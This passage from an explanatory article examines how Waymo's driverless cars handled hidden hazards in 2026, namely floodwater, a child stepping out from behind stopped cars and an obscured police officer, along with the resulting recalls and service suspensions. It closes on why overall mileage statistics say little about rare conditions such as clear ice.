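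Under the UN regulation, the manufacturer must present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. This suits rare hazards better than a fixed list of track tests because the manufacturer can include simulated ice, measured friction and records from the road. But the result then depends on which hazards the manufacturer chooses to analyse and how closely the authority checks the ice rates and tyre models used. In the United States, the safety regulator NHTSA is still collecting comments on guidance for automated driving, including safety cases and testing methods. GlobalAutoRegs lists the closing date as July 2027.

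## What have hidden hazards done to driverless cars on public roads?

Official filings and news reports describe driverless cars that met hazards they could not fully see. The best-documented cases involve floodwater, a child behind stopped cars and a police officer out of view, but none involves ice. All involve Waymo, whose driverless service is much larger than its American rivals', so they do not show whether another company's cars would have done better.

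### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo later reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected floodwater it might be unable to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo had got stuck in high water in the city on 4 April.

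The car could detect the water but not its depth. It correctly inferred that the water might be too deep, but drove in anyway. The filing likewise describes a defect in which, on faster roads, the car may slow down but not stop for a lane that may be impassable. Waymo left the field for the cause blank. The software may have underestimated the chance that the water was deep, or given too little weight to what deep water does to a car.

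Slowing down is a good response to possible ice, but it helps much less with deep water. A 2,200 kg car floats once it displaces 2.2 m³ of water. If its underside covers 8 m² and little water leaks in, this happens when the water is about 28 cm above the underside, however slowly the car drove in. At half that height, the water supports half the car's weight, so the tyres have only half their normal grip to resist a current.

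Waymo restricted its service on the day of the accident, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered all 3,791 Waymo vehicles capable of driving without a human. They did not have to leave the road. Waymo owns them all and had already applied an interim remedy, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when flooding was likely. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

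### Floods after the recall

The interim limits could work only if Waymo knew in time where flooding was likely. *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* (Transport Topics) reports that on 20 May another empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo said the water rose faster than the National Weather Service issued alerts, according to EVwire. The Washington Times (2026) quotes an Atlanta passenger whose Waymo passed one pool of water and then hit a second without slowing as much as she expected.

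Waymo's software patch did not prevent a repeat, and The Next Web concluded that it had not worked. But the recall filing describes limits on where and when the cars could drive, not a new way of responding to water. A car that met a flood despite those limits could therefore make the same mistake as the one in San Antonio.

By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Service in San Antonio resumed in September. By then, Waymo had made its weather alerts react faster and improved the cars' ability to detect floodwater and reroute, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the service opened to everyone in the city on 14 October.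 It is unclear whether Waymo's updates are the final remedy that NHTSA asked for.

Waymo's cars have also stopped for water that others could cross. In early May, one stalled at water on a road in Austin while human drivers in the next lane passed through without difficulty, according to Traffic Technology Today. During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). A second car was disabled at another flooded spot, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that morning.

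Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) suggests that the problem may be harder to solve than it looks. A rough calculation supports this. If driving into deep water is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for harmless water, then, as in the earlier speed-choice example, the car should be cautious whenever the risk is above about 0.1%. If the risk is 1%, 99 out of 100 stops will be unnecessary, and drivers behind will think the car can't handle a puddle. The decisions to stop in San Francisco may therefore have been reasonable but badly carried out. A car that turned round or pulled over earlier would avoid the flood without blocking the road.

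### A child behind stopped cars

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 on a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

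Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on the side away from the Waymo, moved to the front of the car and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large Chevrolet SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph.

The girl was hidden until she came out of the gap. NHTSA (2026), which opened its own investigation five days after the collision, describes the SUV as double-parked, not queuing, but also says she came out from behind it. In a statement quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

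The car's surroundings were good reason to expect a child. It had just dropped off a passenger at the school, children were arriving, and NHTSA also mentions a crossing guard. The car's inferences from these signs are not public. NHTSA is investigating whether it drove cautiously enough for the time and place.

The speed limit at the point of collision was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably above the lower limit moments before. It may have been, but the published figures do not establish it. If the car needed about 3 m for braking, it could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph in the remaining 9 m with a gentle acceleration of about 0.7 m/s².

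Whether 17 mph was a sensible speed is a separate question. A car that brakes from speed v with deceleration a is moving at √(v² − 2ad) after a distance d. The reported speeds give 2ad = 17² − 6² = 253 mph². The next table applies this formula to other starting speeds, assuming that the car begins to brake at the same place and that its deceleration on ice is an eighth as large.

| Speed before braking | Surface | Speed on reaching the child |
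|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | Dry | Stops in time |
| 17 mph | Dry | 6 mph |
| 25 mph | Dry | 19 mph |
| 17 mph | Clear ice | 16 mph |

On this estimate, driving 2 mph slower would have avoided the collision, while driving at the legal limit would have made it far worse. The estimate is rough because the girl was moving too. She came from the car's left and its front right corner hit her, so she had almost cleared its path. Still, 15 mph or less looks like the appropriate speed beside a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time.

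Waymo's defence, quoted by KQED, is that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to the company's peer-reviewed model. By the formula above, that driver would have braked over little more than a third of the distance the Waymo used, so the car's claimed advantage is mainly a faster reaction. The comparison assumes that the human was also driving at 17 mph, and does not show that a careful one would have chosen that speed. Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster car would have done much more harm.

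The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its account. A late-November Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, mentions both federal investigations but no findings from either.

### An officer out of view

The same report covers a recall over how cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) dates the collision to 8 May and reports that the car stopped when the officer signalled. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026), a copy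 of a federal crash report, may describe the same collision. It records a crash in Austin that month at 8 mph, with no reported injuries, at an intersection where police were directing traffic.

In this case, the car had observed the necessary information a few seconds earlier. An agent without memory would treat the intersection as clear, while one that maintains a belief about the hidden officer would keep waiting. It is unclear from the reports why the Waymo moved, and its software may well have had some memory but treated the instruction as finished. Waymo finished updating its whole fleet on 6 November.

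### Winter service

Well-documented cases of a driverless car losing grip on ice seem to be rare or absent. This is only weak evidence that the cars handle ice well, because most driverless services have operated in warm cities, and a car that slides on ice but hits nothing may leave no public record.

Waymo is moving into colder places. It launched in Denver in September 2026, but the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported on 23 November that the company was still testing in snow and other winter conditions. It has also tested in Fairbanks, Alaska, with a specialist at the wheel. A specialist makes such tests much safer, but if they take over whenever the car begins to slide, the tests will not show how the slide would have ended without a driver. Waymo's newest vehicle, called Ojai, is meant to cope better with bad weather. The company has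 said that its cars can recognise ice, but it gave no accuracy figures for clear ice.

A company can also avoid the problem by suspending service. After the trouble in San Francisco on 18 November, Waymo paused service there again on the 23rd, this time before the storms arrived. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote. During the first pause, its app had told riders that service would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear". Waymo gave no measurable limit in that message, such as an amount of rain or a road temperature.

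Suspending service suits invisible ice in that cars do not have to recognise individual patches, but it depends on a forecast. Waymo's recent pauses followed warnings of heavy rain, which are hard to miss, whereas clear ice can form overnight without a storm. The best of the South Korean forecasting programs described earlier typically gave enough warning to finish most taxi rides, but the great majority of its alarms were false. Pausing for every alarm would often leave riders without a car. Waiting for stronger evidence would sometimes leave cars on the road when it froze, and they would still have to reach a safe place to stop.

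### What the overall safety record leaves out

Waymo answers its critics mainly by citing its safety record. According to company data covering 170 million driverless miles, cited in the May 2026 Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, Waymo is 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. This is substantial evidence about ordinary city driving, but it is weak evidence about ice if few of those miles were icy, because even a long road test can hide a rare failure.

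Waymo's icy mileage does not seem to be public. If one mile in 10,000 were icy, the 170 million miles would include 17,000 icy ones. Even if the cars had no crashes on those miles, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that their crash rate on ice was below about 180 per million miles. If they had one injury crash per million miles on ordinary roads and 100 times that rate on ice, the icy miles would add fewer than two crashes to a total of about 170.

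Service suspensions make driverless cars even harder to compare with human drivers. If a company parks its cars in the worst weather while people keep driving, the human figures include crashes in conditions the driverless cars didn't drive in. The company's record then looks better than its driving justifies, unless the comparison is limited to similar weather. Parking the cars may still be the right decision for safety, but it provides no evidence of how they would have driven in that weather.

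Riggs was more optimistic in January, arguing that the fleet learns as it grows and that, because Waymo can send out software patches, it "shouldn't repeat the same error twice". The floods in April and May count against this, at least until there is a full remedy, and so do Waymo's failures to stop for school buses. The Straits Times, citing the Reuters report, notes that most of those violations happened after the company said it had deployed a fix. School buses are on the road every school day, so Waymo could find out fairly quickly that its fix had not worked, but finding this out about a fix for clear ice could take several winters.
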